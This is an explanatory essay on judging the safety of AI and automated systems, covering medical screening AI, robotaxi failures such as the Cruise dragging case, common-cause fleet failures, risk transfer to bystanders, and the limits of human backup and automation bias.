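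More than 1,000 clinics use IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, according to a manufacturer's figure cited in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. More published evidence exists on the accuracy of a competitor, EyeArt. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019) found that EyeArt's sensitivity and specificity were both about 91% over 101,710 patient visits.

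In England's screening programme, EyeArt found 95.7% of the cases that needed referral in 30,405 screening episodes, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. But its specificity was only 54%, so it flagged almost half of the patients who needed no referral. The two studies used different patients and different definitions of a case, and a clinic can't assume either pair of figures will hold for its own patients. A specificity of 54% might be tolerable in England, where trained graders could check the flagged images, but it would be much harder to accept at a clinic that has to send every flagged patient to a specialist.

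Automatic screening can also reach more people. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial in which automatic screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

### What AI replaced in the MASAI trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The program also gave the radiologists decision support, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

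AI therefore replaced the second human reading for most women, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. If one mammogram in ten scores 10 and is read twice, then 100 mammograms need 110 readings instead of 200, which is 45% fewer. The actual reduction was 44%.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which 1.5% of each group had a false alarm. The main outcome came later. It was the rate of interval cancers, which come to light between screenings after a woman has had a clear result. Some of these are cancers that the readers missed, and others have grown since. The full results were:

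| Measure | One or two radiologists with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the MASAI trial, the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that this difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, and it passed because an 18% increase was within its margin. It would also have passed with a margin of 20%, but not with one of 15%.

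Sensitivity rose significantly, by 6.7 percentage points, with no loss of specificity. Unlike the hypothetical machine, the AI-supported method found more cancers without raising more false alarms, so we can prefer it without having to weigh missed cancers against false alarms.

Some of the improvement may be less valuable than it looks. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening, after the trial's follow-up ended, or never. The expert panel thinks finding them was mostly a real benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and longer follow-up can test that view.

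The MASAI trial is strong evidence that one radiologist with this program can replace two without it for most mammograms, but it provides no direct evidence about removing the remaining radiologist. In a Norwegian study of the older software version that MASAI used, 12.9% of the cancers found at screening had scores below 10. In a MASAI-style system, only one radiologist would read those mammograms and would have to notice the cancer. With a newer version, the figure was 6.5%.

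### Microsoft's simulated patients

Reading an image is only part of a doctor's job. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* presented a study, published in Science, of a system that also asks questions and orders tests. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the share of correct diagnoses:

| Simulated cases | Microsoft's system | Generalist physicians |
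|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency cases that led to admission | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The physicians could consult reference materials. The system's tests also cost an estimated one-half to one-third as much as theirs.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the study. The system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play five doctors with different roles, such as choosing tests or arguing against the leading diagnosis. The system starts with a few sentences about the patient. A second model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system or a physician asks for it. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the second model invents a plausible result. A third model grades the final diagnosis and accepts it if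 it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one.

In that version, 21 physicians got 20% of cases right, but they were not allowed to look anything up. The 2026 physicians got 36% on cases from the same journal. Access to reference materials probably explains part of this difference in the human baseline, but the system's lead is far too large to explain this way. That lead is good evidence that the system diagnoses difficult simulated cases better than a generalist working alone.

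However, a generalist can refer a difficult patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether a comparison with a whole hospital team would be fairer, but no one measured how such a team performs.

The simulations also can't measure specificity, or how well a system avoids false alarms. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the journal's cases involved a healthy patient or a harmless condition. The emergency cases fill only part of this gap, because all of those patients were ill enough for a hospital to admit them. A system that readily diagnoses rare diseases could do very well on both sets and still send many people with ordinary headaches for brain scans.

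Simulated patients also answer questions more readily than many real ones. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. MAI-DxO asked about this, and the model playing the patient confirmed it, which led to the right diagnosis for $795. A real patient might have denied it, been too confused to answer or needed to trust the doctor first. The simulation also leaves out injuries from biopsies and delays in test results. Researchers would have to run a trial with real patients to find out whether they do better with the system.

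### Medical decisions without a clinician

At least one regulator already allows a machine to make a limited medical decision alone. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. The agency authorised another, EyeArt, in 2020.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" means no physician reviews the images at the clinic, and that the program decides who needs a specialist rather than making a final diagnosis. An eye doctor then examines the patients it flags and can correct false alarms. Nobody routinely checks the patients it clears, so a missed case may stay hidden until the next screening. The article also notes that the manufacturer takes on liability by contract, which is unusual.

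The FDA relied partly on the trial in primary care clinics when it authorised IDx-DR. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the manufacturer ran another trial at eight clinics in 2023, again with the FDA's advice on the design. This trial tested an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina. The developers of another program, AEYE-DS, also tested it in clinical trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients in total.

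Britain is moving towards staged approval of medical AI. In September 2026, a national commission recommended that new systems start under supervision and tight controls before receiving fuller authorisation, according to BioSpace's *The Regulation Of New Medical Tech Is Becoming A Lifelong Process*. The commission compared this to learner drivers' L-plates. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that all 44 of the commission's recommendations have been accepted.

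A supervised stage could reveal the cases a machine misses, which are the hardest errors to see once it works alone. If clinicians also examine a random sample of the patients it clears, without knowing its answer, they can estimate how many cases it misses. The sample has to be large when the disease is rare. At a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the machine misses about one case in every 900 patients it clears.

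## Who bears the risk and how failures cluster

An average failure rate doesn't show how many failures happen at once or who gets hurt. A machine can match human operators on average and still be able to cause a disaster that no single person could. It can also protect the operator it replaces while putting someone else in more danger.

### One death a year, on average

Suppose 1,000 people do a dangerous job, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of making a mistake that kills someone. Their mistakes are independent. A fleet of 1,000 machines then replaces them, all running the same software. The machines never fail separately, but each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that a shared fault makes every machine kill someone. Both arrangements average one death a year:

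| | 1,000 human operators | Fleet with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a year without a death | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten years without a death | 1 in 22,000 | 99% |
| Chance of 1,000 deaths in a year | practically zero | 0.1% |

The fleet is an extreme case of common-cause failure, in which several units or safeguards fail together for one shared reason.

If a million people are exposed, each has a one in a million chance of dying in a given year under either arrangement. Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths therefore has no reason to prefer the human operators. But a city's hospitals can treat one badly injured person far more easily than 1,000 in the same night, so a shared fault may kill people who would have survived separate accidents.

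The risk of a fault shared across the fleet is also much harder to check. It would take about 3,000 years without the fault to show with 95% confidence that the chance of it occurring in a given year is at most one in 1,000. Adding machines doesn't shorten that time if the fault strikes them all at once, because 1,000 copies running for a year then provide only one year of evidence.

A real fleet would have both separate and shared failures. Suppose its separate failures kill one person every two years, and it also has the one in 1,000 chance each year of a shared failure that kills 1,000. Its expected toll is 1.5 deaths a year, but its record will almost always show about 0.5. The fleet will seem to have halved the human rate of one death a year, even though its expected rate is 50% higher.

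Some regulators set separate limits for large accidents. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE suggests that the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site should be no more than one in 5,000 per year. The invented fleet would fail that test, but the human operators would pass because each of their accidents kills one person.

Shared software has an advantage when a fault does its damage slowly, because the owner can stop every machine sooner than anyone could correct 1,000 human operators. If the 1,000 deaths were spread evenly over a year, about 19 would occur in the first week, and the owner could then stop the machines.

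### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and some cars added to the congestion.

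In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, if each car sends a request every four hours and each request takes a minute to answer, four people can keep up. If a blackout makes every car send a request every ten minutes, the company needs 80 people.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, cites Waymo's count of 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes among the 829 cars in the affected area. In 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars in at least 63 cases.

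One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in firefighters' way at two fires. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests had slowed the hotline too. So the cars, the staff who could free them and the line for reporting them all failed for the same reason. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, notes that some robotaxis also blocked one another, which is hard to resolve if staff deal with each car separately.

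SFMTA acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout itself. The failure was foreseeable. Koopman and Widen had warned in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that a large power cut affecting traffic signals could disable hundreds of robotaxis at once. Waymo apologised at the hearing and said it had adjusted its software and given its hotline staff more training. It declined to disclose how many remote staff it has per car.

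A fault can also come from inside the system. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), attributes the outage to Baidu's cloud system and says service returned to parts of the city after about four months.

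### When a worker's safety costs a bystander

Suppose a mine replaces the drivers of its trucks with software. The trucks cross a public road that people from a nearby village use, and the software is worse than the drivers at noticing people on foot. All the numbers here are invented:

| People at risk | Deaths per 100 years, with drivers | Deaths per 100 years, driverless | Yearly risk to each person, before and after |
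|---|---|---|---|
| 200 truck drivers | 4 | 0 | 1 in 5,000, then none |
| 1,000 villagers | 1 | 3 | 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 33,000 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | |

The change prevents two deaths per century overall, so it meets the requirement of a positive risk balance. It also triples the risk to the villagers. Their new risk is still below HSE's limit of one in 10,000 for members of the public, so neither standard prevents the mine from making the change.

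The main objection to weighing the drivers' gain against the villagers' loss is that the drivers, unlike the villagers, accepted the risk and are paid for it. This objection is weaker if the mine is the only employer in the district, because the drivers then had little choice. The drivers' gain is also less clear if the mine dismisses them. But anyone who rejects the driverless trucks accepts four drivers' deaths to prevent two villagers' deaths.

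The owner may be able to protect both the drivers and the villagers. If gates at the crossing prevented two-thirds of the villagers' deaths, the villagers' risk would return to its old level and the total would fall to one death per century. The owner would then be weighing the villagers' safety against the price of the gates rather than against the drivers' lives. Under ALARP, the owner would have to install the gates unless their cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

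In demining, a faster machine can help bystanders even if it misses more mines. Say a valley has 300 hectares with one mine in each. In a year, a team working by hand clears 100 hectares and misses one mine, while a machine clears 200 and misses six. The hand team leaves 200 mines behind warning signs and one in land released as safe, while the machine leaves 100 behind signs and six in released land. Farmers avoid marked land and plough released land, so a missed mine is more dangerous to them than a marked one. The machine is better for them only if it is less than 20 times as dangerous for a mine to be missed as to be marked.

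### Why a machine without a crew may break down more often

Suppose a crewed mine-clearing vehicle breaks down once every 100 hours, and the crew then has to walk out of the minefield, with a one in 1,000 chance that one of them dies. That is one death per 100,000 hours. If a remote-controlled vehicle breaks down five times as often, nobody has to walk out, and the owner may accept the extra repairs because the machine costs less or saves lives. (If people go in on foot to fetch it each time, at the same risk, there will be five times as many deaths as before.)

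That allowance does not apply to failures that harm other people, such as the vehicle rolling into a village. Removing the crew does not protect the villagers, so they have no reason to accept a higher rate of these failures.

The same breakdown can belong to either category depending on where it happens. A robot that stops in an empty minefield harms nobody, but a robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance may harm someone. Koopman and Widen therefore argue that developers should count the harm that can follow a stop rather than assume that stopping is safe.

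### The Cruise dragging case

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph and seriously injuring her.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without checking.

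California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first reports to federal regulators. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

Cruise estimated in its recall notice that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Under Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once every 5 million miles. A fleet with this fault could still have had fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers.

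### Robotaxis that passed school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, several Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while children were getting on or off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to an August software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements. The change sometimes led a car waiting for a school bus to calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it moved on to get out of the way.

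All 3,067 cars running the release had the fault. Eight weeks passed between the first known case on 22 September and the end of the repair on 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The repair did not end the violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether the bus had active signals, the worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. In November, NHTSA began examining whether the repair was adequate, since most of the incidents happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles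 Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo says its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that human drivers in Austin used to pass school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year. By late January, about halfway through the school year, Waymo's cars had done so at least 24 times. At the old rate, human drivers would have done so about 5,000 times in that period. Waymo therefore did better only if its cars made up at least one in 200 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and the counts alone don't show whether they did.

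### Interference with emergency crews

Robotaxis also get in the way of emergency crews on ordinary days. In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to robotaxi companies about a "clear pattern" of this. Stumpf reports in *'Public Trust Is Earned'* that driverless cars had entered active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this unacceptable, said that emergency scenes are not rare, and threatened enforcement against companies that did not fix the problem.

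San Francisco had an earlier warning in June 2025. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during an emergency, for 38 minutes in total, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the robotaxi company has no crash to report. To measure the harm, someone would have to link the delay to the patient's medical outcome.

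### Does a mistake that no competent person would make count for more?

The pedestrian in San Francisco would have been hurt just as badly if a human driver had dragged her, so on that view her injury should count the same whoever caused it. People also make mistakes that no machine would, such as driving drunk, and we don't usually treat the deaths they cause as less serious just because they are familiar.

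An unfamiliar mistake can be stronger evidence of future harm than a familiar one. If a car drives on with a person underneath it, its software may also mishandle other situations that nobody has tested. An assessor should then expect more harm than the crash record shows, especially if every car in the fleet runs the same software.

Unfamiliar mistakes are also harder for other people to guard against. A child may wait if a car approaches a school bus at full speed, but may start to cross if the car stops. If a driverless car then moves again, its mistake is more dangerous than a human driver's failure to stop at all. Claims Journal reports that the Austin school district recorded a case like this, in which the car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

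Both are reasons to predict more harm. Once a prediction includes them, a further penalty because a mistake looks stupid would count them twice. An extra penalty may be justified if the mistake breaks a duty the victim was entitled to rely on, which is how the law treats negligence.

### Koopman and Widen's criteria

Koopman and Widen think that a lower average is necessary but not enough. They propose that an automated vehicle should meet six criteria:

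1. It causes no more harm overall than human drivers do in comparable conditions, with comparable safety equipment.
2. It does not shift risk onto vulnerable groups, such as children or pedestrians.
3. It almost never drives in a way that would be negligent in a person, and it is good at avoiding crashes that others start.
4. It conforms to the industry's own safety standards.
5. None of its particular behaviours, such as rolling through stop signs, creates an unreasonable risk.
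6. Its developer deals with ethical concerns, such as openness about accidents and who is accountable for them.

It matters that the cars being compared have similar equipment, because a good safety feature can make a bad computer driver look safe. Suppose automatic braking prevents 30% of crashes, and handing control to the computer then raises the number that remain by 20%. The car has 0.7 × 1.2, or 0.84, times as many crashes as the average car without automatic braking. It seems 16% safer, but with a person driving it would have 30% fewer crashes than that average car. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy".

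They argue that a good record does not excuse a particular act of negligence. A driver who runs a red light drunk and causes a crash is still guilty, even after 40 years of safe driving. The comparison supports holding the company liable for each crash. It gives weaker support for keeping the whole fleet off the road, because a court that convicts one driver does not ban everyone who drives equally well on average.

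In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman later restated the criteria as constraints that a vehicle must meet individually, however well it does on the others. He imagines that all American cars become driverless and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He thinks the public would reject this and would have good reason to.

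### The utilitarian reply

A utilitarian, who judges a policy by its total consequences, can answer that rejecting those cars would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. Giving extra weight to children does not necessarily change the result. If each child killed loses 70 years of life and the average victim today loses 40, the driverless cars still reduce the annual loss from 1.6 million years of life to 700,000. Koopman accepts in a footnote that meeting the other constraints may save somewhat fewer lives at first.

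It is also hard to prove that a fleet meets extra conditions. If one road death in 50 involves a child near a school, showing that a fleet matches the human death rate for those children takes about 14 billion miles, 50 times the 275 million needed for all road deaths. If a regulator tests 20 groups separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a fleet that harms no group more than human drivers do has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. Regulators enforcing a ban on risk transfer therefore have to rely mostly on engineering evidence before release and on investigating patterns afterwards.

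The utilitarian has to assume that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, even if the second person never agreed to the exchange. The estimate of total harm must also include shared failures that have not happened yet, which are not in the accident record. And the only options must be the machine as it is or no machine. There would be a third option if Koopman's imaginary company could fix its cars within a month so that they stop at red lights.

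Defenders of extra conditions can assume that people have a claim not to bear more risk for others' benefit. They then have to explain why this claim outweighs the claims of the larger number of people who, though harder to identify in advance, will die without the machine.

Koopman and Widen rely more on the prediction that the public will turn against machines that violate these conditions, so ignoring the conditions will lead to more deaths in the end. A utilitarian could accept the conditions for that reason alone. The evidence for the prediction is mixed. Cruise lost its permits after one terrible crash, but it had also misled regulators, so the crash alone may not have been enough. Waymo has kept expanding despite the school-bus investigations and the blackout.

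## Keeping a human as backup

When people doubt a machine, they often have someone watch it and step in when it fails. If this works, the machine doesn't have to be as reliable. How much less reliable it can be depends on the catch rate, the share of its failures that the watcher notices and corrects in time.

If a machine fails on a share *p* of demands and the human watching it catches a share *c* of those failures, the pair fails on *p* × (1 − *c*) of demands. For a machine that fails once in 1,000 demands, the pair fails once in 10,000 if the human catches 90% of the failures, and once in 2,000 if the human catches half.

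A more reliable machine doesn't always make the combination of machine and human backup more reliable. If a machine fails once in 100 demands and the person watching it catches 95% of its failures, one demand in 2,000 ends in an uncaught failure. If a new machine fails a tenth as often but the catch rate drops to 50%, the rate of uncaught failures stays the same. The drop may not be that large in practice, but there are good reasons to expect one.

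### Why the catch rate falls as the machine improves

The classic account of keeping a human as backup is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which covers process plants and aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate every task they can and leave the rest to the operators. Operators also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and both tasks become harder as the machine improves.

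Bainbridge cites research by Norman Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened twelve times every half hour. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each later half hour.

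A good machine rarely fails, so its human backup has few failures to notice. The invented alarm watcher, for example, fails only about once a week. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They had less at stake than a plant operator, so the percentages may not carry over, but the result suggests that people can miss a larger share of failures simply because failures are rarer.

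An automatic alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Bainbridge points out that making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Operators' skills also fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Someone who has only monitored the process for years may have become inexperienced again, and will usually have to take over when something is already wrong. Operators who run a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. The automatic controls may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until they no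 longer could.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. If a process is simple and cheap to shut down, the machine should do so automatically. Some failures happen within seconds, too fast for a person to serve as backup. Bainbridge says engineers shouldn't build a process if such a failure would have unacceptable consequences and they can't build a reliable automatic response to it. The most successful machines, which rarely need help, may require the most spending on operator training.

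The paper argues from earlier research, so it predicts that the catch rate will fall but not by how much. An owner has to measure the drop, for example by staging failures in a simulator at realistic intervals.

### Automation bias and calibrated trust

A watcher can also look straight at a machine's error and accept it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this form of automation bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and place each in a standard category of suspicion. With each mammogram came a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The radiologists chose the right category this often:

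| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. No patient depended on their answers, which may have made them less careful. But nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, and people should find it easier to stay alert for errors that common than for the rare errors of a good machine.

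Training doesn't remove the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave written cases to 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Those who received correct advice from a language model scored 85% on average, while those who received wrong advice in half the cases scored 73%. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped.

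Telling people to trust the machine less is not a solution either, because someone who distrusts every answer has to redo all the work. The aim is calibrated trust, which John Lee and Katrina See argue in *Trust in Automation* (2004) should vary with the machine's performance and be specific to particular functions and moments. Suppose an alarm watcher misses one alarm in 1,000 overall but one in 20 while the plant is starting up. An operator who always trusts it according to its average performance will trust it too much during start-ups, when it most needs checking.

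Lee and See recommend showing people how the machine has performed in the past and how it reaches its results. However, Bainbridge notes that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them in a way and at a speed that the person can follow, even if another method would work better.

### When failure rates can be multiplied

Without a measured catch rate, multiplying the machine's failure rate by the person's gives an estimate of how often both fail, but only if their failures are independent. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses this method for laboratory hazards. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI assistant misses 30%, the estimated share that both miss is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. For a tired researcher on a night shift who misses half, the estimate is 15%.

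The correct formula multiplies the machine's miss rate by the chance that the person misses a hazard *given that the machine has missed it*. The person's ordinary miss rate can stand in for that chance only if the two miss hazards independently. They often don't, because what is hard for one to detect may be hard for the other. Suppose 20 of every 100 hazards are hidden behind equipment:

| Hazards | Number | Person misses | AI misses | Both miss |
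|---|---|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 80 | 4 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Hidden | 20 | 16 | 18 | 14.4 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 30 | 15 |

The overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%, and the misses are independent within each row. But the pair misses 15 hazards, 2.5 times the 6 we would expect from multiplying those rates. If the machine and the person both relied on the same faulty sensor, the effect would be similar, as it is when a common-cause failure affects a fleet.

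In this example, the person looks just as carefully with the AI as without it. The person might instead act on all 70 hazards that the AI flags and pay less attention to the rest. A person working alone misses 20 hazards, so the pair would then do better only if the person still found more than ten (over a third) of the 30 that the AI missed. In the mammography experiment, only the very experienced radiologists corrected more than a third of the wrong suggestions. Reading mammograms is a different task, so this result only roughly indicates what people would do in a laboratory.

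### Is the pair safer than either alone?

Radpour argues that pairing a person with an AI improves safety because the two make different errors. A language model doesn't get tired, for instance, or develop tunnel vision in an emergency. Radpour accepts that this advantage shrinks when people defer to the AI, and calls the errors they then share the most dangerous kind.

The argument is sound if the AI only adds warnings and the person works as carefully as before and responds correctly to them, because the pair then can't miss more hazards than the person would alone. The Swedish breast-screening trial is encouraging, since radiologists with AI found a larger share of cancers than radiologists without it. But the trial didn't test the AI alone, so it doesn't show that the pair did better than either would alone.

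In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 106 experiments to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Pairs tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. Radpour cites this analysis in support of teaming, but its average result counts against the claim that a pair is safer than either alone. Many of the experiments involved no danger, so the analysis doesn't measure safety directly.

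A machine with a human backup can do worse than the machine alone, partly because the human sometimes overrides a correct decision. Suppose the machine fails once in 1,000 demands, and the human catches 90% of the failures but also wrongly overrides one correct decision in 1,000. The machine and human together then fail about 1.1 times in 1,000, slightly more often than the machine alone. The human helps only if useful corrections outnumber harmful ones, and a better machine leaves fewer useful corrections to make.

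Radpour treats false alarms as a minor inconvenience, which is reasonable when one wastes a minute of a researcher's time, but not when it makes a driver brake hard on a motorway. Checking the machine also takes effort. Bainbridge describes a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

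### One pilot awake, one asleep

On an airliner, two pilots watch the autopilot and each other. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone on long flights while the other sleeps, so that airlines need fewer pilots. EASA says this must be at least as safe as today's two-pilot flights.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for EASA, examined whether such flights could meet this requirement. They went through events such as an engine failure, a fire or a sick passenger, and asked what would replace the second pilot in each. They drew on interviews, a survey of pilots and experiments in two flight simulators. The main gaps were these:

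| What the second pilot does | What equivalent safety would require | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Notices if the other pilot falls ill or asleep | Detection about as fast as a colleague's, which averaged 90 seconds in an earlier experiment | No single instrument detects every kind of incapacity, and cabin crew who look in every 15 minutes may be too late |
| Checks the other pilot's decisions | A check at least as good as a colleague's | Software could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision |
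| Helps in an emergency | A pilot who is fit to help when needed | Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes |

In the simulator experiment on fatigue, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was at the controls. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep, and those flying alone reported being bored throughout, although their workload was comfortable. In the other experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to and corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest as on a normal flight, but by then the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit.

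The pilot would also have to stay strapped in for most of a 150-minute period, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average.

The study concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, as quoted in AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). It did not prove that such flights are more dangerous. The fatigue experiment was small, manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra chances to sleep would leave pilots better rested. But because the manufacturers wanted to remove an existing safeguard, they needed evidence that the replacement would work as well, and the gaps in the evidence counted against them.

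### Remote assistants for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies mostly reverse the arrangement: the car asks a person for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff do not continuously monitor the cars. In an ambiguous situation, a car sends them a question and receives an answer within seconds, which it can use or reject. The questions range from whether a passenger has left a mess to which way to go around an obstacle. Staff also help after crashes. According to the NTSB, when a Waymo car hit a student, who suffered minor injuries, a remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

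This avoids the problem of vigilance, because the staff don't have to notice a failure. However, they can't help with a failure that the car doesn't detect. They also get the cases the software can't resolve. Motional, another robotaxi company, wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share fell to about 6% as its cars got better at driving around them.

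In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at a time for 3,000 cars, which together drove over four million miles a week. That is too few people to drive the cars, but enough to help them often. If each request took 30 seconds to answer, 70 people could answer 1.4 million a week, or one for every three miles driven. Waymo says that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers, and that they send fewer per mile than they used to. It won't say how many they send, and neither will the other six companies that US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned for his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

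Tesla's remote staff can give advice and, as a last resort, drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

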